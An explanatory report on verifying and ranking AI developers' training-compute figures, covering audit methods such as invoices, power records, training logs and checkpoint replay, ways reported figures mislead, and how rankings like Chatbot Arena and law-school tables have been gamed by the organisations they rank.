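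In the newest American proposal, made in November 2026, a panel advising California Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. This would include the compute AI agents use to run experiments, most of which is not counted in any model's training total. The requirement would still establish that the state can ask developers for a compute figure. One panel member, the law professor Gillian Hadfield, had called in 2023 for a national registry of large AI models, but none of the panel's recommendations that CalMatters lists would create a public register of training compute.

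### How an auditor would check a figure

Suppose the developer of the invented model described earlier reports 7 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and reinforcement learning combined. If it used H100s at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, the training took about 49 million chip-hours. That is roughly 23,000 chips for 90 days, at a rental cost of about $98 million.

An auditor would probably start with chip-hours. If the developer rented its chips, the provider's invoices give an independent count. If it owned them, the auditor would have to rely on the developer's own job records. A confirmed total of 49 million hours rules out any compute figure above 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP at 16-bit precision. At the usual utilisation of 30–50%, the figure would be between 5.2 and 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP. This check takes little effort because the records already exist, but they don't show what the chips were doing.

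*Power records* come from a meter, which is harder to falsify than a spreadsheet. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, the invented run would draw 32 megawatts and use 69 gigawatt-hours. A site that drew 10 megawatts over the period can't have hosted it. Training can also leave a recognisable pattern in power use, because thousands of chips pause and resume together. Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts while it trained the Llama 3 models. But converting energy to operations, like converting chip-hours, depends on precision and utilisation, so meter readings are more useful for exposing a false account of where and when a run took place than for refining the estimate of total operations.

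The most precise figure comes from training logs, which record the model's design, the number of tokens in each batch, the number of batches and the error at each step. An auditor can use them to count the operations directly instead of guessing at utilisation. The work takes a few days of an expert's time and requires access to the details that developers most want to hide.

Logs are also easy to edit, so the auditor would compare them with the chip-hours. If the logs accounted for only 30 million of the 49 million hours, the developer would have to explain the other 19 million. Those hours might have gone to failed runs, which most rules exclude, or to a stage of reinforcement learning that the developer had left out. This check works best if it covers every large job on all the developer's chips during the period, because an auditor who sees only the hours assigned to one model can't detect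 work that the developer assigned to something else.

Replaying parts of the run gives stronger evidence that the logs are real. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) describes the basic method. At regular intervals, the developer saves copies of the model's parameters, called checkpoints, along with the data used between them. The auditor picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from the checkpoint at the start of each, and sees whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

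The auditor needs to repeat only a small part of the training run. If a developer had faked 5% of the intervals, the chance that n randomly chosen intervals would include no fakes is 0.95^n, which is below 5% for n = 60. If the hypothetical run were divided into 10,000 equal intervals, repeating 60 of them would take about 295,000 chip-hours and cost around $590,000, or 0.6% of the original run.

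The match is never exact, because chips can round numbers slightly differently each time, so the auditor has to allow some tolerance. Other researchers soon found ways to exploit that tolerance and forge checkpoints with little compute. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed further tests in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. One checks whether each checkpoint does unusually well on the data that the developer says came immediately before it, since a model has a temporary advantage on text it has just trained on. Another requires the developer to commit in advance to the random numbers from which training starts, which prevents the developer from presenting a partly trained model as a new one. These tests caught every forgery method then known, but the experiments used language models far smaller than those in a compute table.

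A more basic limit of replay is that it confirms only the run the developer presents. A company that wanted a low figure could submit genuine records of its pretraining but omit the 10^25 FLOP it had used to generate the data. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes addressing this by having chips occasionally store fingerprints of the parameters they are processing. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips and ask the developer to match each fingerprint to a declared run. The scheme requires secure software on the chips and a record of who owns them, so governments and chip makers would have to set it up.

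In principle, a developer could use a cryptographic method called a *zero-knowledge proof* to convince an auditor that it carried out a stated computation, without revealing the data or the parameters. These proofs still take too long to be practical. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) reports that proving a single training step took about 15 minutes for an image model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving the 500,000 steps in Llama 2-70B's training would take 14 years, before accounting for its having 7,000 times as many parameters as the image model.

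| Check | What it establishes | Cost for the invented run | Known use on a frontier run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours and invoices | A ceiling, and a range of about 1.7-fold | Small | Outsiders' comparisons of published figures |
| Power records | That a site could have done the work | Small | No published audit |
| Training logs | The total under a stated counting rule, if the logs are genuine | Days of expert time, with access to secrets | No published audit |
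| Replay of random intervals | That the logs describe a real run that led to this model | About $590,000 for 60 intervals | None known |
| Fingerprints stored by chips | That the developer left out no large run | New chip software and ownership records | None known |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That the stated computation took place, without revealing it | Far beyond the cost of training | None known |

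For a league table, invoices and logs would be enough in most cases. Together they could reduce the uncertainty from a factor of three or ten to perhaps 10–20%, and most of what remained would come from the counting rule. Replay would be worth paying for when a legal threshold or first place in the table depended on the figure.

### Who would do the checking

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has come closest to such an audit. Its staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to their report, as reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, they saw figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the training compute used in different areas. So a leading developer can let outsiders see its compute data without obvious harm. But METR wasn't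 auditing a total, and Anthropic kept the right to redact anything that wasn't public.

Anthropic used that right to remove much of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could publish its overall conclusions freely. METR acknowledged that readers would have to trust its judgment more than was ideal. Redactions would matter less in a compute audit, because an auditor could confirm one number and publish it without the evidence behind it, much as a financial auditor signs off on revenue without releasing the invoices.

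The auditor's independence matters more when readers can't see the evidence. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, CalMatters reported. Newsom's panel recommended that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. California has already passed two laws to build on. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety and risk, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

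More auditors are due soon under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. It is not yet settled whether these auditors will look at compute. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls, which will probably shape the auditors' work, are not due until 31 January 2027. According to thezvi, the newsletter of the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested using the accord to discuss a different measure, a model's average error after pretraining. An auditor with access to the logs could confirm both compute and average error in one visit.

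### Why developers keep the figure secret

Developers usually withhold training totals because of competition. Rivals can use a total to learn how much a developer can spend on one model and, by comparing it with the model's performance, how efficient the developer's methods are. They can also combine it with prices to guess the model's size, as Nesov did with the Claude models. McCandlish gave a second reason when he defended the redactions in METR's report. He said that publishing exactly what was driving the company's progress would be commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster (reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

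The safety argument for withholding information is stronger for methods than for compute totals. A rival who knew that a model took 7 × 10^25 FLOP to train would still not know how to build it. Disclosing a total can still help rivals, because anyone can infer from an unexpectedly low one that a more efficient method exists and is worth looking for. Anthropic revealed this kind of information in its December 2026 statement about 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish conceded that the disclosure had a competitive downside but said that the public importance of the issue now outweighed it.

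Companies can avoid disclosing their total compute by publishing proportions instead. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reported that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work. The company gave no total, so readers can't use the figure to estimate the size of a training run.

Securities law is a newer obstacle. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and Mowshowitz wrote that a quiet period for newly listed companies restricted what it could say until 14 December. He also cited Section 11 of the Securities Act, which lets investors sue over a misleading statement or omission in the documents for a share offering. If Anthropic published an important number soon after the offering, investors could ask why the prospectus had left it out. He was writing about pretraining error, but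 the argument also applies to compute.

Anthropic published its pretraining error curves and its statement about 10^26 FLOP on 4 December, ten days before the quiet period was due to end. The law evidently allowed some disclosure, although it may have discouraged exact totals. The quiet period is also temporary, and it can't explain why Anthropic published no totals in the years before it sold shares.

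A stock market listing could make a company's figures more believable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts Anthropic's announcement that it had postponed a pretraining run, because nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the run begin. It still accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had also mentioned one in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Misstating a compute total in a prospectus or annual report would carry the same risk, and investors would have a financial reason to challenge the figure.

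## Ways the compute figure can mislead, and how to detect them

Investors' interest in compute figures gives developers a reason to quote flattering ones, even though investors may want accurate ones. A large figure is a sign of money, chips and ambition. When xAI released Grok 4, Alexander Platt, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, said the company was "clearly at the frontier". *Grok 4 is here and analyst says ’don’t bet against Elon’*, an Investing.com article about his note, listed a tenfold increase in compute for reinforcement learning as one of the model's standout features.

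A low compute figure can flatter a developer as much as a high one, by making it seem to get more from each chip. After Anthropic told Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model, the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал ran the story under the headline *Anthropic створила ШІ, який "вміє думати" у рази дешевше за конкурентів* ("Anthropic has created an AI that 'can think' many times cheaper than its competitors").

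Anthropic later made efficiency a central argument of its share sale. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a* (2026) describes a video for investors in which co-founder Tom Brown explains "compute multipliers". A multiplier of four means training the same model with a quarter of the compute. A slide attributed to the presentation plots the multipliers on an axis with no numbers, and the points are described in a footnote as approximate and illustrative. Nobody has independently confirmed the slide's origin. The offer's fact sheet also mentions a more than fourfold gain in "compute efficiency", but that figure measures revenue per unit of compute, not training efficiency.

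Legal thresholds give developers another reason to prefer a low figure. A table used for both publicity and regulation would therefore contain errors in both directions. These wouldn't cancel out, because if companies seeking attention round up and companies avoiding legal duties round down, the gap between them will look wider than it is.

The table shows how far common errors can move a total and how a compiler can catch them.

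| Error | Effect on the total | Record or cross-check |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed used as achieved speed | 2 to 3.3 times too high at 30–50% utilisation | Implied utilisation near 100% |
| Sparse peak used as dense peak | 2 times too high | The chip's specification sheet |
| Size of the cluster used in place of the run | No fixed limit; 2 times for Grok 3 | Job records and the dates when chips came online |
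| Total parameters used as active parameters | 11 times too high for Qwen3-235B-A22B, 18 times for DeepSeek-V3 | The model's configuration file; implied utilisation above 100% |
| A training stage left out | Half the total missing if reinforcement learning matches pretraining | Logs compared with all chip-hours |
| A partner's work left out | A fifth missing for phi-4, if its synthetic data counts | Invoices from cloud providers and data suppliers |
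| Work moved to an uncounted stage | No fixed limit; the headline figure covers 40% of the invented model's operations | Figures for each stage over several years |

### Errors in the hardware figures

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 H100s for 90 days, at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation. The training run uses 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, but someone who assumes the chips ran at peak speed would calculate 7.7 × 10^26.

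The peak may itself be too high, because NVIDIA also advertises a speed for *sparse* arithmetic, in which the chip skips the half of the numbers that have been set to zero. Developers normally train large models with dense arithmetic, which skips nothing. Using the sparse peak raises the total to 1.5 × 10^27, and using the 8-bit sparse peak raises it to 3.1 × 10^27, ten times the true figure.

An H100's sparse 16-bit peak is the same as its dense 8-bit peak, 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, so anyone compiling a table who sees that number needs to check which peak it refers to. Epoch AI lists xAI's first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, at 5.46 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second, or 276,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 1,979 trillion operations per second for each H100-equivalent, so the listing uses the dense 8-bit peak. A reader who took the total for 16-bit capacity would overestimate that capacity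 by a factor of two.

The best check for all these errors is to calculate the implied utilisation from the dense peak at the stated precision, as for Llama 3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3 earlier. A value near 100% suggests that someone used the peak as the achieved speed. A value above 100% is impossible, and suggests that someone used a sparse peak or the wrong precision, or miscounted the model.

Calculating compute from a cluster's peak speed overstates the total, and the error is much larger when the cluster is poorly used. The Information reported that an internal xAI memo put utilisation at about 11% on roughly 500,000 GPUs, so a total based on their peak speed would be about nine times the actual figure. A researcher at a rival company said that most of xAI's competitors found it hard to pass 40%. Gaps between experiments also lower utilisation across a whole fleet, so a single large run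 may have considerably higher utilisation.

Staff can also manipulate utilisation. *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (ypyl, 2026) mentions teams that rerun finished tests to make their usage look higher, though this is thin evidence because it comes from a brief second-hand summary of the reporting. A league-table compiler who relied on chip-hours would count such reruns as useful work, but job records would show the repeats.

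Confusing the size of a cluster with the number of chips used in a training run is harder to catch, because both numbers may be true. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, gives 200,000 H100s as the infrastructure behind Grok 3, while Epoch AI's estimate assumes 100,000. Most of the difference is explained by the growth of the Colossus 1 cluster, which had 100,000 H100-equivalents on 2 September 2024 and about 200,000 GPUs by 17 February 2025, when xAI unveiled the model. xAI's announcement, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), describes the 200,000-GPU cluster as the place where the company was preparing to train even larger models.

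These dates also allow a rough test of Epoch AI's total. Over those 168 days, 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision could have done 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. The estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 is therefore feasible, but reaching it would have taken about 80% of that capacity.

The owner of a cluster may not be the one using it. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all of Colossus 1. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, SpaceXAI owns the chips at the second Colossus site but shares them with Anthropic and the coding software company Cursor. Crediting a developer with every chip it owns could therefore include compute used by a rival.

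Outsiders can use satellite images to check claims about a data center's power capacity. In January 2026, Elon Musk presented Colossus 2 as a one-gigawatt facility, but Tom's Hardware reported that satellite imagery suggested only 350 megawatts of cooling capacity. Epoch AI measures chillers and cooling towers in such images to estimate how much power a site can use, then compares the result with permits and company statements.

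By June the site had reached the capacity Musk had claimed. Epoch AI used chip and power figures from a securities filing to estimate that the computing equipment drew at least 830 megawatts, and its estimates from cooling and turbines were about 850 and 900 megawatts. A whole site typically draws about 1.3 times as much as its computing equipment, so 830 megawatts implies roughly a gigawatt in total. Musk's claim was several months premature, while the filing was consistent with the other estimates. Neither figure can be used to work out how much of the power went into training any particular model.

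### Errors about the model and the work behind it

Parameter counts cause the largest errors in the table, and these errors are hard to correct for closed models. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, also from DeepLearning.AI, lists Grok 4 as a mixture-of-experts model with 1.7 trillion parameters but gives no active count. The six-times rule requires the active count, so a compiler can't apply it here and should leave the active-parameter field blank.

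Computation done by or for another company is easy to miss. Microsoft trained phi-4 on text generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o, so most of the computation behind that synthetic data may never have appeared in Microsoft's training logs. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* reports that Cursor used Colossus 2 for reinforcement learning on its Composer model. Anyone who counted only Cursor's own chips would have missed that stage. A reviewer can look for such gaps by asking for a list of every provider and data supplier and comparing it with their invoices.

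An undisclosed teacher model is the hardest omission to detect. In December 2024, the research firm SemiAnalysis claimed that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus but, instead of releasing it, used it to generate data and score answers for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet (recounted in Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*). The following month, Dario Amodei denied that a larger model had been involved (reported by The Decoder). Sonnet's published performance is consistent with both accounts. Records of where each part of the training data came from would show which is right, but Anthropic hasn't published them.

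People can also misread an accurate figure for one training run as the total compute for a whole research programme. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 NVIDIA chips of the H100's generation, worth around $1 billion. Together they could have supplied the 2.8 million chip-hours behind DeepSeek-V3 in 56 hours. The published total for V3 passes every arithmetic check, but it covers only a small fraction of the computing those chips could do.

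### False reports, favourable readings and real changes

A report is false if the developer's own records contradict it, as when a developer used 9 × 10^25 FLOP under a stated rule but reported 7 × 10^25. An audit can expose the error, and the developer may face a legal penalty. According to National Law Review, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a materially false statement about its compliance with SB 53. That is about 1% of the cost of renting chips to train the invented model, so the fine alone is a weak deterrent. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover is a much stronger deterrent.

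Developers can also lower their compute figures without breaking the rules. For example, the European Commission lets them leave out reward models, so an auditor would have no error to correct. Compilers of league tables can deal with this by asking every developer for the same breakdown and calculating the total from it, instead of accepting each developer's own total. If one exception keeps changing the order of the table, the rule that allows it needs rewriting.

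The figure is often low because developers have changed how they build models. Epoch AI and its co-authors from Google DeepMind compare GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. With that training and more time to reason, o1 scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Spending the same compute on more pretraining would have made almost no difference, so OpenAI had a good reason, unrelated to regulation, to change its methods.

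GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks the total compute used to develop it, including experiments, was probably larger. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A table that showed only final runs would suggest that OpenAI had scaled back.

It is hard to tell from a compute figure why a developer chose a training method. Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models to imitate the much larger Behemoth, which would have lowered their totals under any rule that excludes the compute used to train the teacher model. But smaller models are also faster and cheaper to run, which is reason enough to make them. Whoever compiles the table can record the teacher model and the compute used in each training stage without judging the developer's motives.

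### What xAI claimed about Grok 3 and Grok 4

xAI's announcements are the clearest examples of compute used in marketing. The company wrote that it had trained Grok 3 with "10x the compute of previous state-of-the-art models", without naming the models or giving a total. With Epoch AI's estimates as the baseline, ten times GPT-4 would be 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, while ten times Gemini 1.0 Ultra would be 5.0 × 10^26.

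At the Grok 3 launch, xAI's researchers instead compared the model's compute with Grok 2's, giving a multiple of 10 to 15, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). DeepLearning.AI reports a multiple of at least ten for pretraining alone. xAI also said its Grok 3 models were still training, so even an exact total would soon have been out of date.

The claim about Grok 4 changed as others repeated it. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reported that xAI had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning as it had for Grok 3. DeepLearning.AI wrote that training the whole model took more than ten times as much processing power as training Grok 3.

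Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding* paraphrases xAI as saying it carried out reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining. Suppose this stage took a tenth as much compute as pretraining for Grok 3 and an equal amount for Grok 4, and pretraining compute stayed the same. Total compute would then have risen from 1.1 to 2 times the pretraining compute, or about 80%. A reader who believed the total had risen tenfold would overstate the growth factor more than fivefold.

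Even an 80% increase is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates, which put Grok 4 less than 10% above Grok 3. But Epoch AI estimated Grok 4's chip-hours from what it knew about Grok 3 and from assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up, so its figures can't settle the question. xAI also said that it had made training six times as compute-efficient. If its tenfold claim included that gain, reinforcement learning would have used less than twice as many operations.

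xAI's claims were too vague to convert into a reliable total, and the most misleading version came from someone else's summary, but none of this shows that xAI reported anything false. A compiler should keep such multiples in a notes column until the developer specifies the baseline, the training stage and the date.

### Whether models cluster below the thresholds

If developers are limiting their training runs to avoid legal duties, there should be unusually many models just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP and unusually few just above. Economists look for the same pattern in incomes near the edge of a tax bracket. Whether models cluster this way is still an open question. Kumar and Manning recognise that regulation may discourage developers from releasing models above a threshold, but their forecast doesn't test for clustering, and they fitted it to data from 2017 to 2023, when thresholds had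 barely begun to influence anyone.

Estimation error alone could make a tight cluster of models just below a regulatory threshold look like an ordinary spread. Imagine 20 models, each trained with exactly 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under California's threshold of 10^26. Suppose that outsiders' estimates are correct on average and that 90% fall within a factor of three of the truth, the accuracy Epoch AI claims for its best-supported figures. About nine of the 20 models would appear above the threshold. Seven or eight would have estimates between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26, and about six between 10^26 and 2 × 10^26.

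Missing data can make the compute figure more misleading. Epoch AI warns that models trained with less compute are less likely to meet its criteria for inclusion or to have public documentation. As the largest models move further above a threshold, those below it become more likely to be left out of the data. A developer just under the threshold also has a reason to keep its compute total secret. Estimates based on benchmark scores would overstate the compute used by an unusually efficient developer.

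Clusters can also form because companies with similar budgets buy similar chips. In *Compute-intensive models*, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2 all have estimates between 2.1 and 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about twice the EU's threshold, so avoiding it can't explain the similarity. Some of the similarity may come from the estimation methods, because Epoch AI inferred GPT-4 Turbo's figure from benchmark scores and Mistral Large 2's partly from a test score.

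Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP and, according to backslashN, that many used "considerably less". This is slight evidence against deliberate clustering just below that threshold, since a developer aiming for the threshold would probably have ended up close to it. Anthropic's proposal for a lower threshold is also slight evidence against it. But without exact totals, nobody outside the company can see how the models' compute is distributed.

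The European Commission's AI Office is better placed to run the test, because it can request compute figures for most general-purpose models on both sides of 10^25 FLOP. It would need to check whether a cluster near the threshold appeared only after the law was announced, and whether the cluster moved when the threshold changed. The current review of the threshold may provide an opportunity to do this.

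## What rankings have done to the organisations they rank

Developers have had little to gain so far from a place in a compute table. The best evidence of how they would respond if they had more to gain comes from rankings that already matter to those ranked. Economic theory and research on Goodhart's law help show which of those responses to expect from developers.

### Rewarding one task out of two

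A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores may get higher scores but less curious pupils, because teachers have limited time. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models this problem with an employer who wants several tasks done but can measure only some of them, and a worker who decides how to divide effort among them.

Suppose staff at an AI developer are content to do ten units of work for a fixed salary and will divide it as their managers ask. Work on scale makes the training run bigger, and work on methods improves the data and the training software. A compute table records only the size of the run. The value of the finished model is the units of scale multiplied by the units of methods, so the model is worth nothing without some of each.

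| Pay | Work on scale | Work on methods | Value of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Small bonus for scale | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Large bonus for scale | 12 | 0 | 0 |

If staff get any bonus for scale, an hour spent on methods earns them less than an hour spent on scale, so they all move to scale. A larger bonus makes them work more, but the model is still worthless without work on methods. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best bonus is zero whenever the unmeasured task is indispensable and the worker finds both tasks equally tiring. Staff would neglect methods even if compute were measured perfectly, so auditing the compute figure would not prevent this.

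Real staff probably respond less sharply. In another case that fits the same model, a unit of either kind of work is worth 1, and raising the bonus for scale by 1 adds 1.33 units of work on scale and removes 0.67 units of work on methods. The best bonus is 0.5, half of what a unit of the measured work is worth. If work on scale made work on methods easier, the best bonus would be more than 1. For chips, the two usually compete, because a chip used to extend the final training run isn't available for the experiments that lead to better methods.

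Nobody sets the size of the bonus in a public ranking. It depends on how much money, custom or prestige a higher place brings.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms that people often lump together.

| Type | Why the measure stops tracking the goal | Example in a compute ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the highest scores also picks the largest errors | Models that outsiders have overestimated crowd the top places |
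| Extremal | The measure reaches values at which its old relationship with the goal no longer holds | A developer keeps training a model that has little left to learn from its data |
| Causal | Someone raises the measure by a route that bypasses the goal | A government pays for longer runs to improve its national standing, without better research |
| Adversarial | The people in the ranking have goals of their own | A developer moves work into a stage that the table counts, or out of one |

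The regressional effect can occur without bad behaviour. If the errors in a table vary as widely as the true totals, a model that appears to have ten times the average compute typically has only about three times the average. Most people mean the adversarial type when they talk about gaming, and it can work through any of the other types.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that whether chasing a measure is merely useless or harmful depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is extremely large. When such gaps are fairly common, pushing the measure up can make the real outcome worse. Compute estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten or thirty, which suggests that a compute table is closer to the harmful case, although nobody knows the size of the rarest errors well enough to be sure.

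### Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case in AI is Chatbot Arena, a website that began in 2023 and now goes by the name Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site gives each model a strength, and assumes that a model of strength *a* beats one of strength *b* with probability

a ÷ (a + b)

It then finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to a points scale. On that scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes, and an 11-point lead means winning just under 52%.

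*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the site, and they began the study after one of those models seemed to appear less often than its rivals.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper led by researchers at Cohere, found that some companies were testing many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena under false names and publishing a score for only one. Between January and March 2025 it counted 27 private variants from Meta, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. Including the Arena's separate leaderboard for images brought Meta's total to 43. LMArena, as the site's operator was then called, replied that it had published its rules on private testing in March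 2024 and that any provider could use them. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself in 2025.

Testing many variants helps because the best of several scores is likely to be above average even when the models are equally good. The size of the gain is in dispute. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. These can't both describe the same simulation, since more variants should produce a larger gain. The best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.9. A gain of 100 points from ten variants therefore implies a standard deviation of about 65 points between variants, while a gain of 50 points from 20 implies about 27.

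LMArena objected that the researchers had picked this spread arbitrarily. It calculated that 50 private tests followed by 3,000 votes would raise a score by about 11 points, and that the advantage would fade as new votes came in. The two sides seem to be measuring different things. LMArena's figure covers luck, which later votes correct, while the simulation also covers real differences between variants. A provider that tries 27 variants will find one that suits the Arena's voters unusually well. LMArena regards that as a benefit because it helps companies find their best model, but this is true only if the voters' tastes match what other users need.

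Singh and colleagues also tried the method on the live site. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. LMArena correctly pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the scores are no evidence that one copy was better. But a provider who could publish only the higher score would still have gained four places for a while.

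Private tests also give a company data, because a provider can see the prompt each time its model takes part in a contest. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable parameters together received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%. LMArena complained that the true share for open models was 40.9%, not about 9%, but the study's two open categories add up to 38.6%, so there is little disagreement.

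Old prompts are useful to a developer because visitors repeat them. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January. To see how much the data could help, the researchers trained three copies of a small model with different shares of Arena data. They used an AI judge to compare each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 prompts from the site, then tested each copy on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

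| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena prompts | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge stayed flat or fell slightly. This is roughly what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict when one task is measured and another isn't. LMArena is right that a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge is not the Arena, so the experiment doesn't show how many points a company would gain there.

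Meta's Llama 4 made the problem visible to ordinary users. In early April 2025 its Maverick model rose to second place, but people who tried it thought it worse than models ranked below it. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* recounts that Meta appeared to have entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the one it released. The ranking therefore reflected real votes for a model that the public couldn't use.

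The Arena has since tightened its rules. By April 2026, a provider that wanted an early score had to confirm in writing that the model on the site was identical to the one it would release, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). If the two differ, the Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Any model that a provider has tested anonymously gets a preliminary score until enough new votes arrive after its release. This rule is stricter than LMArena's first proposal, which would have applied only to providers that had tested more than ten variants at once. The site also keeps a public list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues found that 205 had almost stopped appearing in contests while only 47 were officially retired.

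The researchers' main demand was that the Arena publish every private result. The latest rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let providers test several variants privately and withdraw them, with no stated limit beyond what the system can handle. The changes address luck and mismatched models, but a company with the staff to produce 27 variants keeps its advantage over one that can produce only two.

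### Auditing the benchmarks

A ranking can also be wrong because the test behind it is faulty. In October 2026, Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, an initiative that audits benchmarks. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes it as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. It classes each benchmark as verified, flawed or lacking enough information.

Epoch AI had already found serious faults in its own FrontierMath benchmark, a set of very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted. Its makers had taken more care than most. On 12 June 2026 the institute released a new version after finding errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that it corrected 123 problems and removed five in the main set, and corrected 12 and removed seven in the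 hardest tier, a total of 147 out of about 350.

After errors in FrontierMath were fixed, scores rose but the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. But Stanford University (2025) described an audit in which fixing the questions moved DeepSeek-R1 from third lowest to second. A fault changes the ranks if it affects some models more than others, but only the scores if it affects every model equally. In a compute table, counting every multiplication and addition as one operation would affect every model equally. Estimating some developers' compute from benchmark scores and others' from published token counts is more likely to change the ranks.

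### Law schools and Columbia University

The fullest study of a ranking's effects looks at American law schools, which *U.S. News & World Report* has ranked every year since 1990 using test scores, graduates' employment, spending and surveys of reputation. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed administrators and professors for *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) and found that schools had reorganised much of their work around the ranking formula.

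Law schools moved scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high scores on the entrance test. They sent glossy brochures to other law schools, whose staff would vote in the reputation survey. Careers offices spent time tracking down every graduate to record a job, which left less time for advising students. Some schools put applicants with weak scores into part-time programmes, because the *U.S. News* formula counted only full-time students. Others admitted fewer first-year students and took more transfers, whose scores didn't count either. *U.S. News* began to include part-time students in 2009, nearly two decades after the annual rankings started.

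Much of this was within the rules. A school that moved a student to the evening programme still reported an accurate average for its full-time class. Similarly, a developer that moves computation into an uncounted stage can report an accurate total for the stages that are counted.

Espeland and Sauder also describe a self-fulfilling effect. Applicants paid attention to small differences in rank, so a school that slipped a few places by chance could lose strong applicants and then deserve its lower position. Investors and engineers who chose between AI developers by compute rank could have the same effect.

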